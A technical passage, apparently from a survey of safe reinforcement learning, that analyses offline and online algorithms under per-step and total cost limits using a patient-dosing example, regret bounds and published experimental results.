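A dose that is harmless this hour can still raise a patient's total risk, because it changes the patient's state for the rest of the day. Under a per-step limit, the agent needs only the cost of the current action, which the data record directly. Under a limit $b$ on total cost, it has to estimate what a policy will cost from now to the end of the episode. This takes a Bellman backup for costs,

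$$(\mathcal T^c_hf)(s,a)=C_h(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}[f(s')],$$

and a quantifier $\Gamma^c_h(s,a)$ that bounds the error in estimating it.

### An upper estimate of total cost

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent works backward as in PEVI, but it adds the error bound instead of subtracting it:

$$\bar Q^\pi_h(s,a)=\min\big\{(\hat{\mathcal T}^c_h\bar V^\pi_{h+1})(s,a)+\Gamma^c_h(s,a),\;H-h+1\big\},\qquad \bar V^\pi_h(s)=\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)}[\bar Q^\pi_h(s,a)].$$

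If the error bound holds, $\bar Q^\pi_h$ is at least the true backup of $\bar V^\pi_{h+1}$ and exceeds it by at most $2\Gamma^c_h$. Adding up the excesses along the path of $\pi$, as in PEVI's proof, leaves

$$V_c^\pi\le\bar V_1^\pi\le V_c^\pi+2\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi[\Gamma^c_h(s_h,a_h)].$$

The pessimistic estimate of a policy's cost therefore exceeds its true cost by at most twice the policy's own uncertainty. In the dosing task, suppose the total limit is 0.24 incidents a day. If a policy uses only well-recorded doses with $\Gamma^c_h=0.001$, the excess is at most 0.048, so the policy is sure to pass if its true cost is 0.192 or less. If it also gives one patient in ten a single rarely recorded dose with $\Gamma^c_h=0.5$, the excess can rise by another 0.1.

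Bounds on future cost are wider than bounds on immediate cost. At the first hour, the remaining cost could be anything from 0 to 24, so getting the same width from Hoeffding's inequality takes $24^2=576$ times as many records. Bounds that use the variance are much narrower here, because most patients have no incident all day and the variance is therefore low.

### Why the agent can't check one state at a time

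Under the per-step limit, the agent could decide separately for each state which distributions over doses to allow. It can't do this under a total limit, because a dose's contribution to the total depends on how often the policy uses it. A dose with a 20 percent risk adds 0.2 to the total if every patient receives it, but only 0.002 if one patient in a hundred reaches the state where the policy uses it. The same dose in the same state can therefore be acceptable in one policy and not in another. The limit now applies to whole policies, and the allowed ones are those with $\bar V_1^\pi(s_1)\le b$. A calculation that chooses the doses for hour 24 before those for hour 1 can't find the best allowed policy.

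The error bound also has to hold for every policy the agent might consider, because each policy has its own $\bar V^\pi_{h+1}$. The pendulum's table has $15^{5000}$ deterministic policies, so dividing $\delta$ among them would add about 13,500 to the logarithm. We can instead cover the possible values of the 50 states with a grid, as for rewards. A grid that comes within 0.1 of every value between 0 and 100 in each state adds only about 310, and the bound then also holds for randomised policies.

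With linear features, the choice of policies matters more. If a policy always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, a tiny change in the estimates can switch it between two actions with equal estimated rewards but very different costs, so its cost function jumps. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that an earlier version of their paper used such policies and had a mistake in the proof. They switched to softmax policies, whose action probabilities change gradually with the estimates.

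Given bounds that hold for all candidates, the earlier mixing argument carries over to whole policies. Suppose the agent knows the baseline's total cost and may decide at the start of each episode whether to follow the baseline or another policy. The best safe policy $\pi^*$ can appear to exceed the limit by at most its surcharge, so a small share of the baseline makes the mixture pass. The lost return is then at most

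$$2\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[B'_h]+\frac{2H}{b-V_c^{\pi^0}}\sum_h\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[\Gamma^c_h].$$

In the dosing task, the total margin is 0.192, or 24 times the hourly margin of 0.008. But $\Gamma^c_h$ is up to 24 times as wide as the bound on one hour's cost. With Hoeffding's inequality and equal record counts at every hour, the constraint term is about half what it was under the hourly limit, before any allowance for the cover.

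### Putting a price on cost

The usual way to search for a good policy under a total limit is the Lagrangian or primal-dual method. It replaces the limit with a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of cost and considers

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\pi-\lambda\,(V_c^\pi-b),$$

where $V_r^\pi$ is the return. For a fixed price this is an ordinary problem with reward $r-\lambda c$ at each step, so backward calculation works again. The agent starts with some price and finds the best policy for it. If that policy's total cost exceeds $b$, the agent raises the price, and if the cost is below $b$, it lowers the price. It repeats these steps many times and averages the policies.

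Suppose policy A returns 10 and costs 0.1, policy B returns 16 and costs 0.4, and the cost limit is 0.24. The agent maximizes return minus a Lagrange multiplier times cost, so it chooses B when the multiplier is below 20 and A when it is above. If each update changes the multiplier in proportion to the cost minus the limit, B raises it by 0.16 times the step size and A lowers it by 0.14 times the step size. The multiplier hovers around 20, and the agent picks B in about 47 percent of rounds. Averaged over rounds, the cost is exactly 0.24 and the return is 12.8, the highest that any mix of the two policies can reach within the limit. But the policy from any single round is either A, which returns 2.8 less than that average, or B, which exceeds the limit by two-thirds.

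The right price can't be arbitrarily high if some policy stays strictly below the limit. Comparing the optimal solution with the baseline at the optimal price $\lambda^*$ gives

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi^0}}{b-V_c^{\pi^0}}.$$

With A as the baseline, the right side is $2.8/0.14=20$. The price is also the rate at which the best return falls as the limit tightens, so tightening the limit by 0.01 here lowers the best return by 0.2.

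With a fixed dataset, a pessimistic agent subtracts $B'_h+\lambda\Gamma^c_h$ from each estimated backup of $r-\lambda c$, so a larger $\lambda$ also increases the penalty for uncertainty about costs. *VOCE* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with neural networks, training separate estimates that are biased high for costs and low for rewards. In the tabular case, its training rule would raise the estimated cost of action $a$ by $\chi\,\pi_R(a\mid s)/\hat\pi_\beta(a\mid s)$, where $\hat\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, $\pi_R$ is a distribution over the actions to penalise, and $\chi$ sets the strength. If $\pi_R$ gives two doses equal probability, the increase for a dose that makes up 1 percent of the records is 50 times that for one that makes up half. With a count-based bound, the two would differ only by a factor of about 7. The paper's proof of an upper bound covers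 only states and actions in the dataset, although the unrecorded ones are the main worry.

### Tight limits in experiments

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) presents O3SRL, an algorithm based on the Lagrangian. It chooses among a few fixed multipliers $\lambda$, five in the main experiments, spread between 0 and 5. A bandit algorithm keeps a probability for each multiplier and shifts probability away from those at which the penalised return is high. Between changes of multiplier, O3SRL makes ten updates to a policy network using a standard offline method. It doesn't estimate total cost separately, because it needs only the estimated value of $r-\lambda c$.

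Chemingui and colleagues prove that the averaged policy and Lagrange multiplier are close to an equilibrium, where changing either one alone would gain little. The error comes from the offline learner, the bandit algorithm and the gaps between multiplier values. The proof assumes an unbiased estimate of each policy's value, which an offline learner rarely provides. They also argue that if the optimal multiplier is positive, a multiplier of 1 solves the problem equally well. This is false in the example with A and B. At a multiplier of 1, B has a penalised return of 15.84, compared with 12.8 for the best safe mixture. With multipliers capped at 5, the agent would choose B in every round. The cap has to exceed $\lambda^*$, which depends on the scale of rewards and costs.

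The tested version also returns the last policy instead of the average, because storing every policy would take too much memory. The proof doesn't cover this, and the example shows what could go wrong. In practice, the updates are small and each policy starts from the one before, which may reduce the swings.

The experiments use eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 5 per episode, which Chemingui and colleagues describe as stringent. The table divides each cost by the limit, so values above 1 are violations. Each entry is based on three training runs and 20 test episodes per run. FISOR trains policies to avoid any violation, CAPS switches between policies trained in advance, and BEAR-Lagrangian adds a penalty on cost to an offline method.

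| Method | Tasks within the limit | Highest average cost on any task | Average reward over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| O3SRL | 8 of 8 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| FISOR | 6 of 8 | 2.52 | 0.37 |
| CAPS | 6 of 8 | 5.70 | 0.43 |
| COptiDICE | 1 of 8 | 17.40 | 0.55 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 1 of 8 | 30.17 | 0.46 |

O3SRL does best overall, but one of its three runs exceeded the cost limit on the task where its average cost is 0.68. The standard deviation over those runs is 1.18, the largest possible for three non-negative numbers with that average, so one run must have produced a policy with about twice the permitted cost while the other two had almost none.

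The tight limit also lowers reward. On the BallRun task, O3SRL's reward is 0.25 with a limit of 5 and 0.53 with a limit of 40. On BallCircle, the corresponding rewards are 0.62 and 0.76. Part of the loss comes from excess caution, since at the tight limit O3SRL used none of its cost allowance on BallRun and only 6 percent on BallCircle.

### Learning from data that cover only the best policy

The data coverage that O3SRL's guarantee requires depends on the offline learner it uses. *Safe and Efficient* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) gives a primal-dual algorithm, POCC, that needs the data to cover only the optimal policy. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be that pair's share of the data. POCC learns the ratio $w=d^\pi/\mu$, which turns any average under $\pi$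 into a weighted average over the data.

Total cost is a linear function of $d^\pi$, but POCC also allows convex functions of $d^\pi$. For example, an agent could imitate an expert's pattern of visits while limiting the time it spends in dangerous states. Such objectives can't be written as a sum of rewards, so Bellman backups no longer apply.

The weights must describe a possible policy, meaning that the flow into each state matches the flow out, and they must meet the cost limit $\tau$. With finite data, even the true optimal weights may slightly violate both conditions, so POCC allows a slack of $\zeta$ in the flow and $\kappa$ in the cost. At each iteration, it adjusts the weights by a gradient step and raises or lowers a separate Lagrange multiplier for each condition. At the end, it averages the weights and gives action $a$ a probability proportional to $w(s,a)$ times the behaviour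 policy's probability.

The analysis assumes that:

- $d^{\pi^*}/\mu$ is bounded, so the data cover the optimal policy;
- a known convex class of functions contains the optimal weights, and all its members are at most $B_w$;
- a second class of functions is rich enough to detect any violation of the flow condition;
- the objective and cost functions change at a limited rate, and some weights meet the constraints strictly.

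With at least as many iterations as data points $n$, and ignoring the optimisation error, the return falls short by at most a multiple of $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt n)$. The cost can exceed the limit by up to

$$\frac{6L_gB_w\sqrt{2\ln(2|\mathcal W||\mathcal X|/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt n},$$

where $L_g$ limits how fast the cost function changes and $|\mathcal W|$ and $|\mathcal X|$ are the sizes of the two classes. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ better than earlier rates. Their costs are averages over time, however. For a discounted sum, the error is larger by the same factor.

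POCC's cost slack loosens the limit, whereas a pessimistic bound would tighten it. The slack keeps uncertainty from excluding the optimal policy, but the learned policy may then exceed the true limit. A designer who can't accept this could tighten $\tau$ by the bound on the excess, but only if some policy has a large enough margin below $\tau$. With $\gamma=0.99$, $B_w=10$, $L_g=1$ and a logarithmic term of 20, that bound is 38 at a million data points, although average cost can't exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about $1.4\times10^{13}$ data points.

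POCC did much better than this in experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested it in a grid world where the agent had to reach a goal without falling into holes, using 200 trajectories from mixtures of optimal and random behaviour. POCC found the optimal path even from entirely random data. COptiDICE did well when three-quarters of the behaviour was optimal, but failed when most of it was random. On each of five simulated robot tasks, POCC's average cost stayed within the limit, though it reached 93 percent of it on one.

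Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conjecture that primal-dual methods need data on all policies. They reason that the method must estimate the cost of every policy it tries in order to set the Lagrange multiplier, and they cite a result that covering a single policy isn't enough for two-player games. But a game requires data on the opponent's moves because the opponent acts in an unknown environment, whereas the multiplier is a known number in a known formula. POCC also never has to evaluate a poorly covered policy, because its class excludes weights above $B_w$. Using the upper estimate $\bar V_1^\pi$ is another way to avoid the problem, since it assigns poorly covered policies a high cost. The conjecture may still be right for methods that use plain cost estimates.

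### Taking the worst case over whole functions

Adding $\Gamma^c_h$ at every state and action can be needlessly cautious, because errors that would cancel in a policy's average still count in full. PEVI's separate bounds can be needlessly cautious about values in the same way.

Xie and colleagues avoid this for values by bounding each policy's return as a whole. They start with a class $\mathcal F$ of possible value functions. For each policy $\pi$, they keep every $f$ in the class whose estimated Bellman error is at most a threshold $\varepsilon$:

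$$\frac1n\sum\big(f(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2-\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum\big(f'(s,a)-r-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2\le\varepsilon.$$

The second sum is needed because the next state is random, so even the true value function has a positive squared error. The best-fitting $f'$ shows how much of that error is unavoidable. Among the functions that remain, the lowest value at the initial state is a lower estimate of the policy's return, and the algorithm picks the policy with the highest such estimate. For a cost limit, the agent would require the highest value at the initial state among all consistent cost value functions to be at most $b$.

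Xie and colleagues assume that the function class contains a good approximation to each policy's value function and to the backup of every function in the class. This assumption lets them compare the learned policy with any policy that the data cover. They measure coverage by how much larger a function's Bellman error can be on the states and actions the comparison policy visits than on the data, so data from well-recorded states can make up for sparse data from similar ones.

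In linear problems, their error bound grows with $\sqrt d$, while PEVI's grows with $d$. PEVI's extra $\sqrt d$ came from covering the matrices in its error bounds, and these functions contain no such matrices. With 750 features, the extra $\sqrt d$ is a factor of about 27. The advantage applies when there are few actions.

Repeating the search for the worst function for every policy takes a lot of computation, so Xie and colleagues also give a practical version that adds the Bellman error as a penalty and improves the policy gradually. Its error bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/5}$ for general functions and $n^{-1/3}$ for linear ones. Halving the bound therefore takes 32 times as much data for general functions and 8 times as much for linear ones, instead of 4 times. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from preferences between recorded trajectories, uses this version as a base algorithm.

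### WSAC and its reference policy

Wei and colleagues extend whole-function pessimism to costs in an algorithm called WSAC. It compares each policy with the one that collected the data. One learned function makes the policy's return look as low as possible by comparison, and another makes its cost look as high as possible, with a penalty on both for disagreeing with the data. The policy then improves its score on

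$$f_r(s,a)-\lambda\,\max\{f_c(s,a)-f_c(s,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\,0\},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy that the designer supplies. The price $\lambda$ stays fixed, and the policy gains nothing by being cheaper than the reference.

WSAC measures disagreement with the data by the average Bellman error under many different weightings. Noise from random next states cancels in these averages, so WSAC doesn't need to correct for it. The function class therefore doesn't have to contain Bellman backups, and the statistical error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The data need to cover only the reference policy. If the function class is accurate, then with high probability WSAC's return is at most slightly below the reference's, and its cost exceeds the reference's by at most a small error plus $V_{\max}/\lambda$, where $V_{\max}=1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight on cost.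 With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=10{,}000$, the last term is 0.01. Such a large $\lambda$ slows optimisation, because standard methods need a number of updates proportional to $\lambda^2$ to guarantee the same accuracy.

This guarantee is relative to the reference policy, so if the clinicians' policy is the reference and exceeds the limit, WSAC may exceed the limit too. Wei and colleagues note that WSAC would be near-optimal if the reference were the optimal policy, but the algorithm uses $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in every update, so the designer would already need to have the optimal policy. The guarantee of Xie and colleagues does not require having the comparison policy, which appears only in the proof.

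Of seven methods tested on four simulated tasks, only WSAC stayed within the cost limit on every task. Its average reward was 0.41, at 51 percent of the permitted cost. Imitating the safe trajectories in the data earned a similar reward, 0.38, at 80 percent of the permitted cost, but exceeded the limit on one task.

### Testing one finished policy

Another approach tests a single candidate policy instead of bounding every candidate. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a minimum return and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy whose return is below that minimum with probability at most $\delta$. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) describes how methods of this kind split the data in two. They use one part to choose a candidate, by any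 method, and the other only to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm keeps the baseline.

Because the test data played no role in choosing the candidate, the candidate counts as fixed and the proof needs no cover. For a cost limit, the test would estimate the candidate's total cost from $n$ held-out trajectories by importance sampling:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigg(\prod_{h=1}^H\frac{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}{\bar\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}\Bigg)\sum_{h=1}^Hc_h^i.$$

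The product corrects for the difference between the candidate $\pi$ and the behaviour policy $\bar\pi$, whose probabilities the agent must know. A concentration inequality then gives an upper bound on the true cost. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), by the same researchers, developed such bounds for returns.

The test certifies only the candidate policy's expected total cost over the mix of patients in the data. It doesn't require linear features or a class of value functions. If the candidate is identical to the clinicians' policy and causes 0.14 incidents a day, the empirical Bernstein bound typically needs about 2,600 patients to show that it meets the limit of 0.24.

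But the test often fails good policies that differ from the clinicians'. Suppose the candidate policy always gives a particular dose, and clinicians gave that dose two-thirds of the time at each hour. Only one patient in 17,000 received the candidate's doses for all 24 hours, so the test can use about six of 100,000 held-out patients, too few for a useful bound. If clinicians had given the candidate's dose 95 percent of the time, the test could use 29 percent of patients. The test therefore suits short episodes and policies close to the clinicians', whereas methods based on Bellman backups can combine hours from different patients.

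If clinicians never gave a dose that the candidate uses, the data contain none of the resulting trajectories, so the estimate leaves out their costs and can be too low. An underestimate is safe for a lower bound on returns that can't be negative, but not for an upper bound on cost. An agent can avoid this problem by putting a lower bound on $H$ minus the total cost, so that every missing trajectory counts as having the highest possible cost, though this usually makes the bound much wider.

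Repeated testing weakens the guarantee as well. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of an error over $k$ rounds at $2\delta$. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to $k\delta$. With ten candidates and $\delta$ at 5 percent, the chance of accepting a bad one could be as high as 50 percent, rather than the 10 percent given by the original bound, unless the agent divides $\delta$ among the tests.

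Thomas et al. (2019) extend the approach to any undesirable behaviour that a user can define within a class the designer specifies, and call algorithms with such guarantees Seldonian. Some implementations relax the guarantee to get narrower bounds. A tutorial from Seldonian ML uses Student's t-test, which is approximate unless the estimates are normally distributed, and labels the result "quasi-Seldonian".

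All these tests depend on accurate records. Ozisik and Thomas found that a couple of existing methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted data points. Importance weights help explain why. In the example with 100,000 patients, each of the six who count toward the estimate has a weight of about 17,000. If a clerk fails to record one incident for one of them, the estimated total cost drops by 0.17, or 70 percent of the limit.

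## What changes when the agent gathers its own data?

Unlike an agent with a fixed dataset, an agent that treats one patient after another can try a doubtful action and use the result for later patients. It must still respect the cost limit from the first patient on, so it stays pessimistic about costs. For values, it uses the upper end of the error bound, adding $B'_h$ instead of subtracting it. This optimism makes the agent more likely to choose actions it knows little about, as long as they pass the cost test.

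An online agent follows a policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$ and updates it before the next one. Every episode affects somebody, so the usual measure of performance is regret, the total return lost while learning:

$$R_K=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(V_1^{\pi^*}(s_1^k)-V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1^k)\big),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best safe policy. If regret grows like $\sqrt K$, the average loss per episode shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$. If it grows in proportion to $K$, the agent never stops losing.

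The earlier example has one decision and a cost limit of 0.2. The baseline earns 0.4 at a known cost of 0.1, and a second action earns 1 at a cost of 0.2, which the agent doesn't know. At first the agent has no records of the second action, so its upper cost is 1 and the agent may take it in at most 11 percent of episodes. A pessimistic agent values the untried action at zero and never takes it. An optimistic agent takes it as often as the cost test permits, and each new record raises that share. The table assumes that the recorded average stays at 0.2 and uses the 95 percent Hoeffding bound for each sample size.

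| Records of second action | Episodes needed | Regret of optimistic agent | Regret of baseline alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 350 | 150 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 1,840 | 500 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 12,700 | 1,620 | 7,620 |

Optimism limits regret because the agent collects data where its estimates are too high. If its estimated value $\hat V_1^k$ is at least the optimal value, its loss in episode $k$ is at most $\hat V_1^k-V_1^{\pi_k}$, where $V_1^{\pi_k}$ is the true value of the policy it follows. Without a constraint, this difference is at most twice the sum of the error bounds along the agent's path. Each visit to a state-action pair adds a record, and the error bound for a pair with $n$ records shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Over $K$ visits, the $1/\sqrt n$ terms add up to at most $2\sqrt K$.

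### Why doubt about cost has to raise the value

This argument requires $\hat V_1^k$ to be at least the optimal value, but the cost test can make it lower. Suppose the agent knows all rewards and transitions, so $B'_h$ is zero, and it first chooses between two states. State Y gives a guaranteed reward of 0.7 at low cost, and state X offers the two actions from the example. With no records of the second action, the best mixture that the cost test permits in X is worth $0.4+0.6\times0.11\approx0.47$. The agent therefore goes to Y in every episode, never learns that the second action is safe, and loses 0.3 each time.

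The remedy is a larger bonus that also rewards uncertainty about costs. The offline mixing argument showed that the agent can give the best safe choice a share of at least $\gamma=m/(m+2B)$, where $m$ is the baseline's safety margin and $B$ is the cost bound on that choice. For the mixture to look at least as good as the optimal value $V^*$, a bonus $b$ has to satisfy $\gamma(V^*+b)\ge V^*$. It is therefore enough to take

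$$b=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}V^*=\frac{2B}{m}V^*\le\frac{2HB}{m}.$$

In state X, the bonus on the second action must be at least 4.8. The action then appears to earn 5.8, although no reward can exceed 1. If the agent capped each action's value at 1, the mixture would be worth 0.47 again and the bonus would have no effect. The randomised algorithm of Amani and colleagues avoids this by capping only the value of the whole mixture.

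### Regret under a per-step limit

Their deterministic algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, requires every action it takes to have an expected cost of at most $\tau$. Before each episode it fits the costs by ridge regression, treating the baseline's cost as known, and keeps the actions whose upper cost meets the limit. It then works backward through the steps, adding to each estimated value the bonus

$$\Big(1+\frac{2H}{\tau-\tau_h(s)}\Big)\beta\,\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},$$

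and takes the permitted action with the highest total. Here a single multiplier $\beta$, of order $dH$, covers errors in both costs and values. Let $\kappa$ be the largest value of the factor in brackets. Amani and colleagues' bound is

$$R_K\le2H\sqrt{T\ln\frac{dT}\delta}+(1+\kappa)\beta\sqrt{2dHT\ln\Big(1+\frac K{d\lambda}\Big)},\qquad T=KH.$$

The first term accounts for randomness in the transitions. The second is of order $\kappa d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K$. In the dosing task, with 24 hours and a margin of 0.8 percentage points, $\kappa$ is 6,001, which makes the second term about 3,000 times larger than it would be without a constraint, when $\kappa=1$. Reaching the same guaranteed average loss would take about nine million times as many patients.

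When Roknilamouki and colleagues repaired the covering argument in this proof, they added a factor of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)}$. They also gave costs and values separate bonuses, which matters more. With $\tau$ measured from the baseline's cost, their bound is of order

$$d^{3/2}H^2\sqrt K+\frac{dH^2\sqrt K}{\tau},$$

apart from logarithms. As in the separated offline bound, the margin divides only the error in costs, which has the smaller multiplier. For the dosing task with 100 features, the constraint term is about 12 times the other one, again ignoring constants. (The abstract of their paper multiplies the whole bound by $1+1/\tau$, which makes the result look weaker than it is.)

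Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI on random problems with 5 features, 3 steps and a limit of 0.5, over 10,000 episodes. It never exceeded the limit, but an unconstrained algorithm that subtracted a multiple of the cost from the reward did. Larger multiples reduced both the violations and the reward. The comparison provides little evidence about the formula for $\beta$, because the researchers tuned $\beta$ by hand.

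The randomised version was tested on Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with dangerous squares and sometimes slips sideways. Its success rate was similar to that of CISR, a method in which a teacher intervenes to prevent unsafe moves. The limit was loose. It allowed a 10 percent risk of entering a dangerous square on each move, so a policy that took the full 10 percent on each of 20 moves would fail 88 percent of the time.

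### When the agent can't take a smaller step

The mixing argument requires an option between the baseline action and the best action. A randomised policy can always create one by mixing the two, but a deterministic policy needs an actual action in between. SLUCB-QVI therefore assumes that the set of action features is star-convex around the baseline's features.

Suppose the baseline has features $(1,0)$ and no cost, while a better action has features $(0,1)$ and a cost of 0.3, with a limit of 0.5. Records of the baseline contain no information about the second feature's weight. The better action's upper cost stays at 1, so the agent never tries it and its regret grows in proportion to $K$. If an action with features $(0.5,0.5)$ exists, its cost is at most 0.5 even in the worst case. The agent can try it, learn the weight, and move further along the line. (Amani and colleagues use a similar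 example with a limit of 2. No cost in their model can exceed 1, so an agent that knew this could accept both actions immediately.)

Star-convexity fails for the car at a junction because it has no safe action between waiting and accelerating hard. Roknilamouki and colleagues replace star-convexity with the Local Point Assumption, which has two parts. Every feature vector within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the safe action's must belong to some action (apart from directions in which no features vary). Any action whose cost is within $\iota$ of the limit must also have a short line of available actions leading back toward the safe one.

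NCS-LSVI begins with a phase in which it only takes random actions at distance $\varepsilon$ from the safe one. The safe action has zero cost, the weight vector has length at most $\sqrt d$, and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\tau/\sqrt d$, so each trial has cost below $\tau$ and is safe before the agent has learned anything. Because costs are linear, the agent can estimate the whole weight vector from small deviations in every direction. It can therefore certify hard acceleration without having tried anything close to it. After this phase it knows costs to within about $\iota$, which also keeps the certified set stable enough for the covering argument.

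The initial phase can be very long. It takes at least

$$\frac{2d}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\frac{16\beta_2^2}{\iota^2}-\lambda\Big)$$

episodes, where $\beta_2$ is the multiplier for costs. With 5 features, a limit of 0.5, noise of 0.01 and $\lambda=1$, choosing $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\iota=0.1$ gives about 2.2 million episodes. In a simulated merging task, 2,000 such episodes were enough for regret to flatten out, and the car stayed in its lane for every phase length tested. The method also relies completely on linearity. If the cost of hard acceleration doesn't follow from the costs of gentle driving, the agent may certify a dangerous action with great confidence.

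### States that have no safe action

All these algorithms assume a known safe action in every state. But a dose that is harmless now could, an hour later, leave a patient in a state where every dose exceeds the limit. Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) allow for such states in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*. They assume only that the agent knows one safe plan from the starting state, covering every state the plan could reach.

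The algorithm works backward from the last step to find the states it can certify. At each earlier step, it permits an action only if every possible next state is certified and the upper cost meets the limit for each of them. Even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an uncertified state rules the action out. The agent therefore needs a list of the possible next states in advance, but not their probabilities.

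Doubt about safety at hour 20 can now prevent the agent from choosing the best dose at hour 1. Shi and colleagues add bonuses for uncertainty about the costs of the current transition, of later steps and of the first step. They also assume that small changes in an action's features cause only small changes in later rewards and transitions. The regret is of order

$$\frac{d^{3/2}H^3\sqrt K}{\Delta_c},$$

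where $\Delta_c$ is the smallest margin along the known plan, reduced by an allowance for how much the cost can vary between possible next states.

They also prove a lower bound, with $\Delta_c$ in one of its two terms:

$$R_K\ge\max\Big\{\frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\ \frac H{24\Delta_c^2}\Big\}.$$

Shi and colleagues conclude that their algorithm is within a factor of $H^2\sqrt d$ of the best possible, up to logarithms, but this factor omits the margin $\Delta_c$. When $K$ is large, the first term of the lower bound dominates, and the upper bound is $H^2\sqrt d/\Delta_c$ times that term. The lower bound shows that a small margin must increase regret, but not that the increase must keep growing with $\sqrt K$.

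### Stopping when nothing passes the test

The agent may also reach a state where it can't certify any action. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, handle this case with an emergency stop. Their method, MASE, uses an uncertainty quantifier $\Gamma$ with the same definition as the safety quantifier $B_h$, but without a separate function for each step. If $\mu$ is the estimated cost and $b_h$ is the limit at step $h$, the permitted actions are

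$$\mathcal A_h^+=\{a:\min\{1,\mu(s_h,a)+\Gamma(s_h,a)\}\le b_h\}.$$

If the set contains any actions, the agent has to choose one of them. If it is empty, the agent stops before acting, and the environment returns to its starting state.

The limit may change from step to step, so the method also covers a budget for the cost that actually accumulates. With no discounting, $b_h$ is what remains of the budget. If the budget is 1 and the first two actions cost 0.3 and 0.5, the next may cost at most 0.2. If every action's upper cost exceeds 0.2, the agent stops.

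Stopping keeps the agent safe but doesn't teach it to avoid the situation. MASE therefore replaces the reward for the previous action with

$$-\frac c{\min_a\Gamma(s_{h+1},a)},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and $s_{h+1}$ is the state in which it had to stop. With $c=1$, the penalty is 2 if the smallest error bound is 0.5 and 100 if it is 0.01. The reasoning is that an early stop may be due only to ignorance, while a stop with accurate cost estimates means that no safe action exists. As the estimates improve, MASE recalculates the penalties in its stored data, and any standard algorithm can then learn from the modified rewards.

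This is the opposite of the bonus in SLUCB-QVI, which encourages the agent to visit states where it is unsure what is safe. The difference makes sense if each stop requires a person to intervene. But the formula uses the smallest error bound among all actions, even if the action with that bound is known to be unsafe. Suppose one action is certainly dangerous, with $\Gamma=0.01$, and another is untested and may be fine, with $\Gamma=0.5$. The penalty is then 100, although the agent doesn't know whether the state is a dead end.

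The agent can't resolve such a doubt by trying the action, since it may not take an uncertified action even once. It has to infer the cost from similar actions elsewhere. Wachi and colleagues prove safety and near-optimality for a version that does this with a generalised linear model. If the costs were kept in a table of unrelated cells, the agent could not make this inference and the state would stay closed forever. Stopping also has to be harmless. A person can carry a robot back to its starting point, but handing a patient back to a clinician doesn't restore the patient's earlier condition.

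### Planning under a limit on expected total cost

MASE doesn't cover limits on expected total cost, where the agent has to judge a whole policy at once. With a known environment, it can do this by choosing how often each event should occur. Let $z_h(s,a,s')$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ at step $h$, takes action $a$ and moves to $s'$. These probabilities form an occupancy measure. Expected total reward and cost are both linear in it, for example

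$$V_c^\pi=\sum_{h,s,a,s'}z_h(s,a,s')\,C_h(s,a).$$

The numbers describe a possible policy if the probability of entering each state equals the probability of leaving it, and if the transitions match the environment:

$$\sum_{a,s'}z_{h+1}(s,a,s')=\sum_{s',a}z_h(s',a,s),\qquad z_h(s,a,s')=P_h(s'\mid s,a)\sum_y z_h(s,a,y).$$

Together with the starting probabilities and the cost limit $b$, these conditions give a linear program. Dividing the probability of each state-action pair by the probability of its state gives the policy.

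An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities replaces the last condition with an interval around each estimated probability, and the new conditions are still linear. Solving this extended program gives both a policy and transition probabilities that fall within the intervals. The program has 3.75 million variables for a table the size of the pendulum's, and the agent solves it again before each episode.

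Some algorithms of this kind allow violations and bound their sum, which can be misleading if low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. In the earlier example with a limit of 0.24, an agent alternated between policies costing 0.1 and 0.4. Its deviations above and below the limit cancel exactly, but it exceeds the limit in 47 percent of episodes. Counting only the positive excesses gives an average of 0.075 per episode. Stricter methods require every episode's policy to meet the limit, given a baseline policy $\pi^0$ with known total cost. Let $\Delta=b-V_c^{\pi^0}$ be the baseline's margin, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions.

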